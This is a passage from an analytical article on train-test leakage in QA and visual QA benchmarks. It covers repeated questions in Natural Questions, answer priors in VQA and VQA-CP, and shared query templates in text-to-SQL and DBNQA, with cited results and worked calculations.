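For Natural Questions, the question-overlap stratum has a weight of 0.325. Any question in it also has answer overlap, so the answer-overlap-only stratum has a weight of $0.636 - 0.325 = 0.311$, and the no-overlap stratum gets the remaining 0.364. For BART,

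$$0.325 \times 67.6 + 0.311 \times 10.2 + 0.364 \times 0.8 = 21.97 + 3.17 + 0.29 = 25.43,$$

and $21.97 / 25.43$ is 86%. For FiD,

$$0.325 \times 71.3 + 0.311 \times 48.3 + 0.364 \times 34.5 = 23.17 + 15.02 + 12.56 = 50.75,$$

and the share from repeated questions is 46%. The same calculation gives 71% for T5-11B and 54% for RAG. If answering a repeated question were no easier than answering a new one, all of these shares would be 32.5%.

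The sums fall about a point short of the reported totals of 26.5 and 51.4 because the numbers come from different sets of questions. Lewis and colleagues measured answer overlap on all 3,610 test questions but question overlap on only 1,000, so the weight of 0.311 is the difference between a full count and an estimate. The accuracies are also uncertain. BART's 67.6, for example, comes from about 325 questions and has a standard error of 2.6 points. The sum falls short for all seven systems, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Since they all answered the same sampled questions, the sample was probably a little harder than the full test set or had slightly fewer repeats.

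The calculation also shows that repeated questions contribute only 1.2 points of the 25-point difference between FiD and BART, because both systems do well on them. The rest comes from the other two-thirds of the test set. Leakage here therefore makes a good system and a poor one look more alike, whereas in ComplexWebQuestions it exaggerated the benefit of training a reading model on the benchmark.

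### People do repeat questions

A repeated question in a test set may reflect real use rather than a mistake. The questions in Natural Questions come from Google users, and a search engine that answered a query correctly last week should answer it correctly today. *PAQ* (2021) describes one system built on this principle, RePAQ, which answers a new question by finding the closest match in a store of 65 million automatically generated questions with answers. When RePAQ is right, the stored question is a paraphrase of the new one 89% of the time.

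In a 2020 competition for systems that use little disk space, a system of this type came first on automatic scoring in both tracks for the smallest systems (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*). The competition also provides some evidence that the repeats aren't just an accident of one random split. The organisers built a new test set by the same procedure as Natural Questions but labelled it in early 2019, after the original, and their baseline systems scored only slightly lower on it than on the original.

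For a company that will face the same stream of questions, the total score may be the right measure, in line with Kapoor and Narayanan's exception. But 32.5% is a poor estimate of how often people repeat questions, because Natural Questions contains no identical queries, which are common in real search traffic. The rate also depends on the size of the training set, since more training questions mean more chances of a match. The case for using the total score is even weaker for the other two benchmarks. Nobody runs a service for questions scraped from trivia websites, and the makers of WebQuestions collected its questions by following search suggestions from one to the next, which tends to produce near-duplicates.

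Separate scores avoid the problem because readers can apply their own rate of repeated questions. From the figures above, BART would score about 5.1 on a test set without repeated questions, and FiD about 40.9. If 10% of a service's questions were repeats, the expected scores would be 11.4 and 43.9. At 60%, they would be 42.6 and 59.1. These estimates assume that the mix of other questions stays the same, but they are much more useful for choosing between the two systems than a single total for each.

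### Are new questions harder anyway?

Memorization can explain only part of the drop in scores from one stratum to the next. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries, small numbers and public figures, are likely to appear in the training set. The no-overlap stratum therefore contains disproportionately many obscure answers, which would be harder even for a system that had never seen the training set.

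The middle stratum helps to separate the two effects. Its answers all occur in training, as do the answers to the repeated questions, so rare answers should matter less when comparing these two strata. BART scores 57.4 points lower on the middle stratum than on the repeated questions, and FiD scores 23.0 points lower. On the no-overlap stratum, BART drops another 9.4 points and FiD another 13.8. For both systems, the larger drop occurs when the training set no longer contains a paraphrase of the question. Repeated questions could still be easier for other reasons. For example, people tend to ask repeatedly about famous things, which have more text written about them.

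Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, looked more closely at what makes new questions difficult. They broke each question into parts: the question word, the verb, the entities with Wikipedia pages, and any other details. They then sorted test questions into three categories, by program first and with human checks afterwards:

- *Overlap*: a single training question contains all the parts, and an annotator confirms that it is a paraphrase.
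- *Compositional generalization*: every part occurs somewhere in training, but no single training question has them all. "When is the next scandal episode coming out" is an example, since the training set has a question of this form about a different series.
- *Novel entity*: the question mentions an entity that no training question mentions.

For Natural Questions, the categories contain 837, 1,105 and 597 questions. Almost 30% of the test set is unclassified, so the category scores can't be combined into an overall score, unlike the scores for the strata.

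| System (Natural Questions) | Overlap | Compositional | Novel entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| RAG | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| DPR | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| T5-11B, closed-book | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART, closed-book | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

All three systems that search Wikipedia did better on questions about new entities than on new combinations of familiar parts, so unfamiliarity does not seem to be their main difficulty. The closed-book models, however, scored lowest on new entities. In a small experiment with 100 questions, Liu and colleagues replaced the new entity with one from the training set, in both the question and the retrieved passages, and FiD gave the same answer 73% of the time.

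Among the compositional questions, accuracy was lower for entities that appear often in training. Many of these entities are countries, and Wikipedia has many passages about a country that look relevant but aren't. For example, when asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD gave the number of farms. Such questions are also often ambiguous, for instance because the right answer depends on the year.

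Part of the gap arises during retrieval. DPR's retriever found a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 89.5% of overlap questions but for only about 75% of questions in each of the other two categories. The new questions may be harder to search for, or leakage may also affect retrieval, because the retriever was trained on the benchmark's training questions. If a control retriever that was not trained on those questions showed the same gap, difficulty would be the better explanation.

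Liu and colleagues ruled out common question patterns as the reason systems do better on repeated questions. Systems do better on common patterns, such as "who plays [entity] in [entity]", but these are about equally frequent in all three categories. Memorization remains the main explanation for BART, which gets almost nothing right without it. For FiD, it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from memorization and how much from question difficulty, and 34.5 probably understates how it would do on new questions with ordinary answers.

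### Long answers: ELI5

Repeats seem to be even more common in ELI5, a benchmark built from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and get paragraph-long answers. Its makers tried to remove similar questions by comparing their words. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, took 300 questions from the validation set and used a neural retriever to find the seven most similar training questions for each. Three crowd workers then judged whether each pair was roughly the same question, on the same topic, or neither. Of the 300 questions, 81% had at least one paraphrase among their seven matches, and all had at least one match on the same topic.

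This figure is less firm than those of Lewis and colleagues because the crowd workers often disagreed (their agreement beyond chance was 0.29, where 1 is perfect) and, with seven candidates per question, a few generous judgements can raise the percentage. Krishna and colleagues checked the labels themselves. They also tried an automatic paraphrase detector, which found repeats for only 46% of the same 300 questions and tended to miss pairs with very different wording. A later replication would also depend on the detector, but *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021) confirmed the overlap with a different measure of sentence similarity and found much less of it in a newer version of ELI5.

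With so many repeated questions, copying answers from the training set should score well. Krishna and colleagues tested a program that takes the longest answer to any of the seven retrieved training questions. They scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. It got 21.1 on the validation set, ahead of RAG's 16.1. But a program that repeats the question five times got 20.0, so beating RAG on this metric doesn't prove much.

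ROUGE-L also makes it hard to compare scores on repeated and new questions in ELI5, because it barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones there. Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 24.6 on questions that the detector marked as repeats and 24.2 on the others. With the human labels, it scored 24.3 on repeats and 24.8 on the others, though the second group had only 53 questions. The same kind of comparison on Natural Questions gives gaps of dozens of points, but given the weakness of ROUGE-L, the small gaps in ELI5 don't show that repeats are unimportant there. The system's score also hardly changed, from 24.4 to 24.2, when Krishna and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia passages it had retrieved with random ones. They suspect that it didn't use the passages partly because the training set already covered so many of the questions.

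### Search agents and other recent systems

Natural Questions and TriviaQA are still used, above all for *search agents*, language models that write their own search queries and can search several times before they answer. Many developers follow the procedure of an agent called Search-R1. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) describes this procedure as training on 169,615 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, and testing on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks. One of the seven is Natural Questions, with the test set that Lewis and colleagues examined.

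Papers usually report one score per benchmark for these agents. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) also distinguishes "in-domain" from "out-of-domain" benchmarks, which is useful but doesn't separate repeated questions from new ones within a benchmark.

In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked for overlap with Search-R1's training data. They counted a test question as similar to a training question if the two shared an accepted answer and at least 60% of the distinct words in the pair. Of the 51,713 test questions, 1,108 (2.1%) had a match, and 14 were identical. The 2.1% is an average over seven benchmarks, most of which have little connection with the training questions, and Qian and colleagues don't say how the matches are distributed. If most of them were in Natural Questions, they could make up close to 30% of its test set, as Lewis and colleagues' findings would suggest. The word-based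 test also misses looser paraphrases. For example, Lewis and colleagues list "who has scored more goals in the premier league" and "most goals scored by a premier league player" as a repeat, but the two share only four of 13 distinct words.

Search-R1 seems to have gained less from the repeats than BART did. Dr. Free and a similar search agent, Dr. Zero, learn from questions that a language model makes up, without any benchmark's training set. With the same underlying 7-billion-parameter model, they scored 39.7 and 40.6 on Natural Questions, and Search-R1 scored 39.3. With a smaller model, they beat Search-R1 by about four to six points. A gain as large as BART's should have put Search-R1 well ahead. However, the training methods differ, so some other weakness could hide a modest gain from repeats, and the underlying model may have seen Natural Questions before any of this training began.

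Another approach is to test on invented facts. *ReSeek* (2025) introduces FictionalHot, a benchmark with a synthetic collection of documents to search, and reports that Search-R1 gets 3.4% of its questions right, down from 39.3%. Search-o1, which prompts a language model to search without training it on the benchmark, also fell, from 15.1% to 2.0%. Because both lost roughly nine-tenths of their score, most of the drop must come from the difficulty of FictionalHot rather than the loss of remembered questions.

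Most other checks are for exact matches. *FlexiSLM* (2026), which presents a model that listens and speaks, reports that seven of 1,000 TriviaQA questions and 15 of 1,000 from WebQuestions exactly matched its training data. Under a looser criterion of 70% shared words, the counts were 73 and 69. Only exact matches were removed from the test sets, which changed the models' scores but not their ranking. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) describes a reader trained on Natural Questions after exact matches were removed. It also reports a search for shared passages, which found them for 97.8% of the question groups in MuSiQue, another multi-step benchmark. A shared passage is weaker overlap than a shared question, since the same passage can answer many questions.

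*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues for publishing such checks, but warns that matching strings of words misses paraphrases and acknowledges that overlap isn't always bad. For Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues have already done the laborious part of a better check and released their labels, so any team that has kept its agent's answers can calculate the three scores without retraining.

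## Answers that can be guessed from the type of question: visual question answering

In the first VQA dataset, each *question type*, meaning the first few words of a question, has nearly the same answer frequencies in training as in testing. This leak doesn't depend on related pairs of questions, unlike leaks through siblings and paraphrases, which stop when the particular training questions responsible are moved to another set. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", a program that always answers "yes" is right 87% of the time, without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image.

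"Yes" is such a common answer because the workers who wrote the questions were looking at the photographs. People seldom ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless they can see one, and the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time.

Suppose a program always gives the most common training answer for the question's type. If $p_t$ is the share of test questions of type $t$ and $a_t$ is the most common training answer for that type, the program's expected accuracy is

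$$\sum_t p_t \, P_{\text{test}}(a_t \mid t).$$

A random split makes the test frequencies $P_{\text{test}}$ nearly equal to the training frequencies, so $a_t$ is usually the best guess for the test set too. A group split would not help, as with the invented question about the arches of the bridge in Norby.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports a score of 35.1 for this program on the first VQA dataset. A neural network that reads the whole question but gets no image scored 48.2, and MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA competition, scored 61.0 with the image. MCB was only slightly better than the network without images on yes/no questions (81.6 to 79.1) and on questions with numerical answers (34.6 to 33.7). Almost all of its advantage came from the remaining questions, about colours, objects and so on, where MCB scored 52.2 and the other network 28.8.

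### A second image for every question

Goyal and colleagues repaired the dataset by collecting more data. For each question, they showed a worker the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked the worker to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. The result, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of questions and images, nearly twice as many as the original dataset.

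A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both members of a pair, so it should get at least one wrong. But some questions, such as "What color is the banana?", nearly always have the same answer, and workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. That leaves about 614,000 original items and 479,000 new ones, so a model without images could still in principle get about 614,000 of the 1,093,000 right, or 56%. The true ceiling is a little higher because in about 9% of cases the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the original.

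Goyal and colleagues tested models trained on the original dataset on the validation set of VQA v2. MCB fell from 60.4 to 54.2, and two other models that use images each lost 6.8 points. The question-only model also lost 6.8 points, so the same guessing could explain roughly the whole loss in the models that use images. Training on VQA v2 raised MCB to 59.1, but part of that recovery came from having twice as much training data. With a training set of the original size, it reached 56.1.

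The new images made guessing less effective, but the question-only model still scored 43.0 after training on VQA v2. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the training and test sets of VQA v2 still have similar answer frequencies, so any remaining imbalance in one is also in the other.

### Different frequencies in training and testing

Agrawal and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept the questions but divided them differently. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", where a *prior* is how common an answer is for a given question type. There is one version for each VQA dataset. Their procedure has four steps:

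1. Pool the training and validation questions. (The answers to VQA's own test questions are not public.)
2. Put all questions with the same type and the same answer in one group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both things are white, but not if the dog is black.
3. Move the next unassigned group to the test set. List the words in the question types and answers of the test groups that do not yet occur in any training group, then move the unassigned group that covers the most listed words to the training set.
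4. Repeat step 3 until the test set has about a third of the questions, and put the remaining groups in the training set.

A small invented dataset of 120 questions shows how this works:

| Question type | Answer | Questions | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the | Red | 20 | Test |
| What color is the | White | 40 | Training |
| What color are the | White | 20 | Test |
| What color are the | Red | 40 | Training |

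The program starts by moving the first group to the test set. None of its five words ("what", "color", "is", "the" and "red") is in the training set yet. The second and fourth groups would each cover four of them. Suppose the program adds the second to the training set. It then moves the third group to the test set, which leaves "red" and "are" uncovered, and the fourth group covers both. The test set now has 40 questions, a third of the total, so the program stops.

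Every word in the test set also occurs in training, and each colour is the answer to half of the questions in both sets. But "white" is always the answer to "What color is the" in training and never in testing. A program that gives the most common answer for each question type would score 67% under a random split and zero under this one. A model that recognizes the colour in 40% of the images and guesses the most common answer for the rest would score $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.67 = 80\%$ under a random split and 40% under this one.

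VQA-CP separates the answers less completely because a few annotators may have voted "yes" on a question in the "no" group, so answering "yes" still earns partial credit. In the second version, 99% of the distinct content words in test questions also occur in training questions, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain much of a fall in score.

However, the new partition allows the same photograph to appear in both the training and test sets. The first version contains about 370,000 questions, three per photograph, so it has about 123,000 photographs. The training set uses roughly 118,000 of them and the test set 87,000, so at least 82,000 must be in both. A model could in theory benefit from seeing a test photograph in training, but any benefit was small compared with the effect of the changed frequencies.

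| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the type | 35.1 | 8.4 | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Question only | 48.2 | 20.2 | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Question and image, basic | 54.4 | 23.5 | 51.6 | 19.7 |
| NMN | 54.8 | 29.6 | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| SAN | 55.9 | 26.9 | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| MCB | 61.0 | 34.4 | 59.7 | 36.3 |

Agrawal and colleagues trained each model separately for each column. All of them lost between 23 and 32 points on the new splits. SAN weights regions of the image by their relevance to the question, and NMN assembles a network from specialized parts according to the question's structure. SAN was slightly ahead of NMN on both ordinary splits but behind it on both new ones.

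These drops are larger than what the models had gained from guessing, because relying on a prior that no longer holds gives worse results than having no prior. On yes/no questions, MCB's accuracy fell from 77.9% on VQA v2 to 41.0% on VQA-CP v2, which is below chance. In the first version of VQA-CP, the usual answer to "Is there a" questions is "no" in training and "yes" in the test set, and every model's accuracy on these questions fell by about 70 points. On questions with neither yes/no nor numerical answers, MCB lost only 11 points.

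VQA-CP's test set is deliberately unlike any natural collection of questions, so its scores show how strongly a model depends on the training frequencies. They don't predict its accuracy anywhere else, whereas scores on ComplexWebQuestions 1.1 estimate how a system would do on questions from new seeds. There was also no control model to check whether the new test questions were harder for other reasons.

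Unlike Talmor and Berant, Agrawal and colleagues repeated the division, making four VQA-CP v2 splits with different random seeds. Their model, GVQA, is based on SAN and separates recognizing what is in the image from working out what kind of answer the question calls for. GVQA beat SAN by an average of 7.1 points across the four splits, with a standard error of 1.4, but scored 3.8 points lower than SAN on the ordinary VQA v2 split.

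### Scoring well by reversing the frequencies

Over the next two years, researchers published methods for reducing this dependence and tested them on VQA-CP. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that many of the gains came from the way the dataset was split. For each question type, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the reverse of those in the training set, so an answer that is common in training is probably wrong in testing. In the invented colour dataset, a program that always avoided the training colour for the question's type would get every test question right.

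They criticize three practices. First, most methods relied, deliberately or not, on knowing how the split had been made. Second, because VQA-CP has no validation set, almost all researchers used test scores to choose settings or decide when to stop training. That favours whichever version happens to reverse the frequencies best. Third, to show that a method did no harm on ordinary questions, researchers usually retrained it on VQA v2. This tests a different copy of the model on data where yes and no are about equally common, so there is little to reverse and the damage does not show.

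To demonstrate the problem, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately useless methods. One picks answers at random, using only the question type, but inverts the training frequencies so that rare answers become likely. Another takes BUTD, a standard model that attends to objects detected in the image, and always discards its preferred answer in favour of the second choice. A third adds copies of the training questions with randomly chosen images, and penalizes BUTD for giving the correct answer a high score on them. The penalty's weight is adjustable. They also set aside 8,000 training questions, to see how the same trained model would do when the frequencies had not changed:

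| Method | Set-aside questions | VQA-CP v2 test | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| BUTD | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| BUTD, preferred answer discarded | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| BUTD, random images, weight 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| Learned-Mixin+H, earlier published method | not reported | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |

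The last four columns are test scores, first overall and then by answer type. Random guessing with inverted frequencies beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. It uses no images and gets almost none of the other questions right, yet its overall score of 31.8 was slightly higher than GVQA's 31.3.

The random-image method had the best overall score, 16.6 points above plain BUTD, but it gained only 0.3 points on the "other" questions and lost 10.5 on the set-aside questions. The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, would have shown a loss of only 2.7 points. With a lower penalty weight of 5, the method gained 2.0 points on "other" questions and lost 5.5 on the set-aside ones, so it may bring a small real improvement in addition to the effect of reversal. Teney and colleagues recommend concentrating on "other" questions because they have too many possible answers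 for reversal to work well.

The criticism applies to the methods that came after VQA-CP, not to the original finding. The six models in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison predate the split, so their designers could not have exploited it. The models' drops in accuracy remain good evidence that they had relied on answer frequencies.

### Keeping the training set and changing the test

Two later benchmarks keep the ordinary training set unchanged and select unusual questions for testing, so researchers can evaluate a single trained model on both the ordinary test and the harder one.

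In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (2020), Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues built GQA-OOD from GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about photographs. GQA's annotations group questions by context as well as by wording, so questions about roses and questions about violets are in separate groups. They kept the groups with the most uneven answers and classed an answer as rare if its count was at most 1.2 times the average count in its group. For example, if the answers in a group were "red" 30 times, "white" six times and "blue" three times, the average would be 13 and the limit 15.6, so "white" and "blue" would be rare. They also made a validation set in the same way, so researchers don't need to tune models on the test set.

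BUTD scored 49.1 on frequent answers and 42.1 on rare ones, and the best model, LXMERT, scored 57.7 and 49.8. Rare answers might be harder, as with the obscure answers in Natural Questions, so Kervadec and colleagues tested this by training a model on a correct list of the objects in each image instead of the image itself. Its accuracy barely depended on how rare the answer was. The reasoning is therefore no harder for rare answers, although unusual objects may be harder to recognize.

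Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, used a program to search the VQA v2 training set for shortcuts that combine the question with the image. One such rule is to answer "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. That rule is right for 98% of the 667 training items it applies to, but fails when someone asks what sport the field in the background is for. The program found about 1.1 million rules, roughly 90% of which use both words and objects. Their benchmark, VQA-CE, consists of the 63,298 validation items for which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer.

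BUTD's score fell from 63.5 on the full validation set to 33.9 on these counterexamples. ViLBERT, a newer model with extra pretraining, fell from 67.8 to 39.2. Some of each drop must come from difficulty, since items that break every common pattern would be harder even for a model that used no shortcuts. Comparing the models is more informative. BLOCK, another model, scored 0.4 points higher than BUTD overall but 1.0 lower on the counterexamples, so its lead came entirely from items that a shortcut could answer.

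Both benchmarks also support Teney and colleagues' suspicion about the methods designed for VQA-CP. Here are two of them, added to BUTD:

| Method | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD, rare answers | VQA-CE, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD alone | 39.74 | 42.1 | 33.91 |
| With RUBi | 44.23 | 35.7 | 32.25 |
| With Learned-Mixin | 52.05 | 32.2 | 34.26 |

RUBi and Learned-Mixin train with a second predictor that is not given the image, to discourage the main model from learning to guess answers from the question alone. Learned-Mixin gained 12 points on VQA-CP but only 0.35 on the VQA-CE counterexamples, and it lost ten points on GQA-OOD's rare answers. For the GQA-OOD test, Kervadec and colleagues left out one of the method's penalties, which had made the results on GQA worse. Dancette and colleagues tested seven methods on VQA-CE, and the largest gain was half a point, from the random-image method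 that Teney and colleagues had built as a demonstration.

### Current models without the image

Developers now usually test general-purpose models on a visual benchmark without training them on its questions. Changing the partition should therefore barely affect these models' scores, as with the control models for ComplexWebQuestions. But the models may still not need the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images and videos were removed from six benchmarks.

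That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because most of the questions are multiple choice and one of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions that Asadi and colleagues describe as having four options, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 correctly without images (47.9%), which is 63% of its normal score of 76.0%. Subtracting the 25 percentage points expected from random guessing from both scores lowers that share to 45%. The same calculation gives 35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both shares are large for a benchmark whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could answer.

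In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five smaller commercial and open models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. They discarded 40.7% of the questions because the models averaged above 50% on them, or above 80% for yes/no questions. Accuracy without images was 66.7% on AI2D, which has questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro.

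On other benchmarks, models score much lower without images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on open-ended questions from existing benchmarks. The models got 40–69% right with the image and only 5–9% without it. These models have at most about 11 billion parameters, and Singla and colleagues did not run the test without images on the larger commercial models, which know more. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, reports that a model without images solved four of 522 tasks on all three attempts. It solved 67 at least once, mostly by luck on questions with two possible answers. How much models depend on the image thus varies greatly between benchmarks, probably in part because the questions have different formats.

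A model that answers correctly without the image may be using general knowledge or the benchmark's answer frequencies. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate the two by training a text-only model on some of a benchmark's questions and testing it on the rest. On MMMU, this training did not help (34.2 before, 33.6 after), yet GPT-4o got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without images, probably using what it learned in pretraining. On VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in videos of rooms, the same training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7.

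VSI-Bench has the same leak as the first VQA dataset, since more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 training questions with the benchmark's own templates and trained a video model on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7). The training and test questions were about different rooms, so this was already a group split, but it did not stop the model from learning the answer frequencies.

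In a more extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's private test set, it outscored all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Keeping test questions private protects against memorized answers, but these questions have the same origin as the public ones and presumably share their patterns.

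Brown and colleagues tried to repair VSI-Bench by deleting 54% of its questions, chosen because their answers were easy to predict from answer statistics. The trained video model's score dropped from 57.1 to 48.7 with the video and from 44.7 to 32.0 without it. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas deleting the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4.

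## Shared templates and query structures

The templates behind VSI-Bench gave away which answers were common. When the task is to translate a question into a formal query, a shared template can give away most of the query. DBNQA is a collection of 894,499 question-query pairs for DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. It contains the questions "Is robot comics in the publishing industry?" and "Is tiger aircraft in the aerospace industry?", and a program generated both from one template. In simplified form (ASK requests a yes-or-no answer):

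```
Question:  Is <B> in the <A> industry?
Query:     ASK WHERE { <B>  industry  <A> }
```

If the robot comics question is in the training set and the tiger aircraft question is in the test set, a model only has to recognize the pattern and copy two names into the slots. It doesn't have to infer which relation the wording refers to or how to structure the query, because the training query supplies both. The two questions can have different answers, so a search for repeated answers would not find the problem.

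When a benchmark has many questions per template, a random split almost guarantees that the training and test sets share templates. DBNQA takes its templates from two older benchmarks, one from each selected question. Those benchmarks have about 5,500 questions together, so DBNQA has at most about 5,500 templates, with at least 160 questions per template on average. If a random 80% of the questions go to training, practically every template of that size will appear in the training set. A model can therefore do well on the whole test set by learning a few thousand patterns.

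### A system that can only fill in templates

Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, built a system that can only produce queries whose form appears in its training set. It translates questions into SQL, the standard language for databases made up of tables. The system stores every training query with the names and numbers replaced by slots. A small neural network then reads the question, marks the words that belong in slots such as "city1", and picks a stored template.

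They tested it under two kinds of split. A *question split* treats each question-query pair as a separate item, so the same query can appear in both training and testing with different names or wording. A *query split* is a group split. It counts queries as one if they are identical once variables replace the names, and it puts that query and all its questions into a single set. The table compares the template filler with a neural model that writes queries piece by piece and can copy words from the question. The scores are the percentage of queries that match the reference.

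| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template filler, question split | Template filler, query split | Copying model, question split | Copying model, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 0 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 | 0 | 71 | 20 |
| Scholar (academic papers) | 4.2 | 52 | 0 | 59 | 5 |

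The template filler can only score zero on a query split, but it did strikingly well on the question splits, where it beat all five neural systems on Advising. The training set contained the templates for 100% of the test questions in Advising, 84% in Scholar, 78% in GeoQuery and 69% in ATIS. The template filler would have matched these percentages if it had always picked the right template and filled it correctly.

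The copying model could in principle write new queries, but it rarely did on Advising's query split, where 675 of its 705 outputs matched another query in the dataset except for the names. It did better on ATIS, with 111 correct queries out of 347.

The choice of split matters less where queries seldom repeat. Academic, another dataset about publications, has 1.1 questions per distinct query, and the copying model's score on it fell only from 81 to 74. The dataset's questions are also unusually regular (every one begins with "return me"), which probably helped on the query split.

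Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both a question split and a query split. If a dataset covers everything its users will ask, a question split is a fair test of whether a system copes with different wordings. But a system trained on "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" and "What courses meet on Fridays?" should also be able to find Professor Smith's Friday courses, and a question split may never test that.

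### Holding out templates in DBNQA

Linjordet and Balog (2020), in *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, ran a similar experiment on DBNQA. The dataset doesn't record which template produced each question, so they had to reconstruct the matches. Most of the templates came from LC-QuAD, a benchmark of 5,000 questions with its own 80/20 split. They held out the templates that came from LC-QuAD's test questions, identifying them by matching both the relations in the query and the wording outside the slots. They used nearly the same rule to match DBNQA's questions to the held-out templates, and put every match in the test set. They randomly split the remaining questions into training (90%) and validation (10%).

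This gave them 659,313 training questions, 73,257 validation questions with familiar templates and 148,397 test questions with unseen ones. They tested each trained model on both smaller sets, so a difference in training can't explain a gap between its two scores. For comparison, they also trained the models on five random splits.

The three models treat SPARQL as a foreign language to translate into. One is a plain recurrent neural network, and the other two add *attention*, which gives more weight to relevant words of the question while the network writes each part of the query. The scores are BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words the output shares with the reference query, on a scale from 0 to 100:

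| Model | Random split, test | Familiar templates, validation | Unseen templates, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 62.5 | 65.0 | 41.1 |
| Global attention | 79.2 | 85.1 | 54.4 |
| Local attention | 80.5 | 84.7 | 54.6 |

The model with local attention scored 30 points lower on unseen templates than on familiar ones. It scored 80.5 on the random split, close to its score on familiar templates, as one would expect if nearly every question in a random test set has a familiar template.

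Linjordet and Balog did not run the queries, so the BLEU score of 54.6 doesn't show how many questions the model got right. SPARQL queries share so much wording that one with the wrong relation can still score well. In *FRASE*, Diallo and Zouaq (2025) trained Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on LC-QuAD 2.0, a successor to LC-QuAD with about 30,000 questions from 30 templates. On a random split, where all 30 templates occur in every set, Phi-4 had a BLEU score of 86 but an accuracy of only 37%. When they held out six templates for testing, BLEU fell substantially, but accuracy and F1 rose slightly.

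The held-out queries in that experiment were about twice as long as those in the random test set, and with only six templates, the result depends heavily on which ones were chosen. Still, a drop in BLEU is a poor guide to how many correct answers a system will lose. The DBNQA results are good evidence that the models reproduce familiar templates much better than new ones, but they are little help in estimating how many more questions the models would get wrong.

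The unseen templates were also not entirely new. LC-QuAD's questions were generated from 38 hand-made query shapes, and Linjordet and Balog's procedure does not restrict each shape to a single set. A held-out template could therefore have the same shape as a training template and differ only in its relations and wording.

The models with attention learned something that carried over to unseen templates. Linjordet and Balog trained each model on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training data, and both models with attention kept improving on unseen templates as well as familiar ones. The model without attention didn't improve in BLEU on either. Some of the benefit may come from seeing more names, which any query needs, but a model that had only memorized templates should gain little from more examples of the same templates.

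In another experiment, half of the held-out LC-QuAD questions were moved back to the training set. BLEU on unseen templates rose to 42.6 for the model without attention and 56.9 for the model with local attention, but fell to 53.1 with global attention. The smaller test set contained different questions, so changes this small don't mean much.

### What counts as the same template

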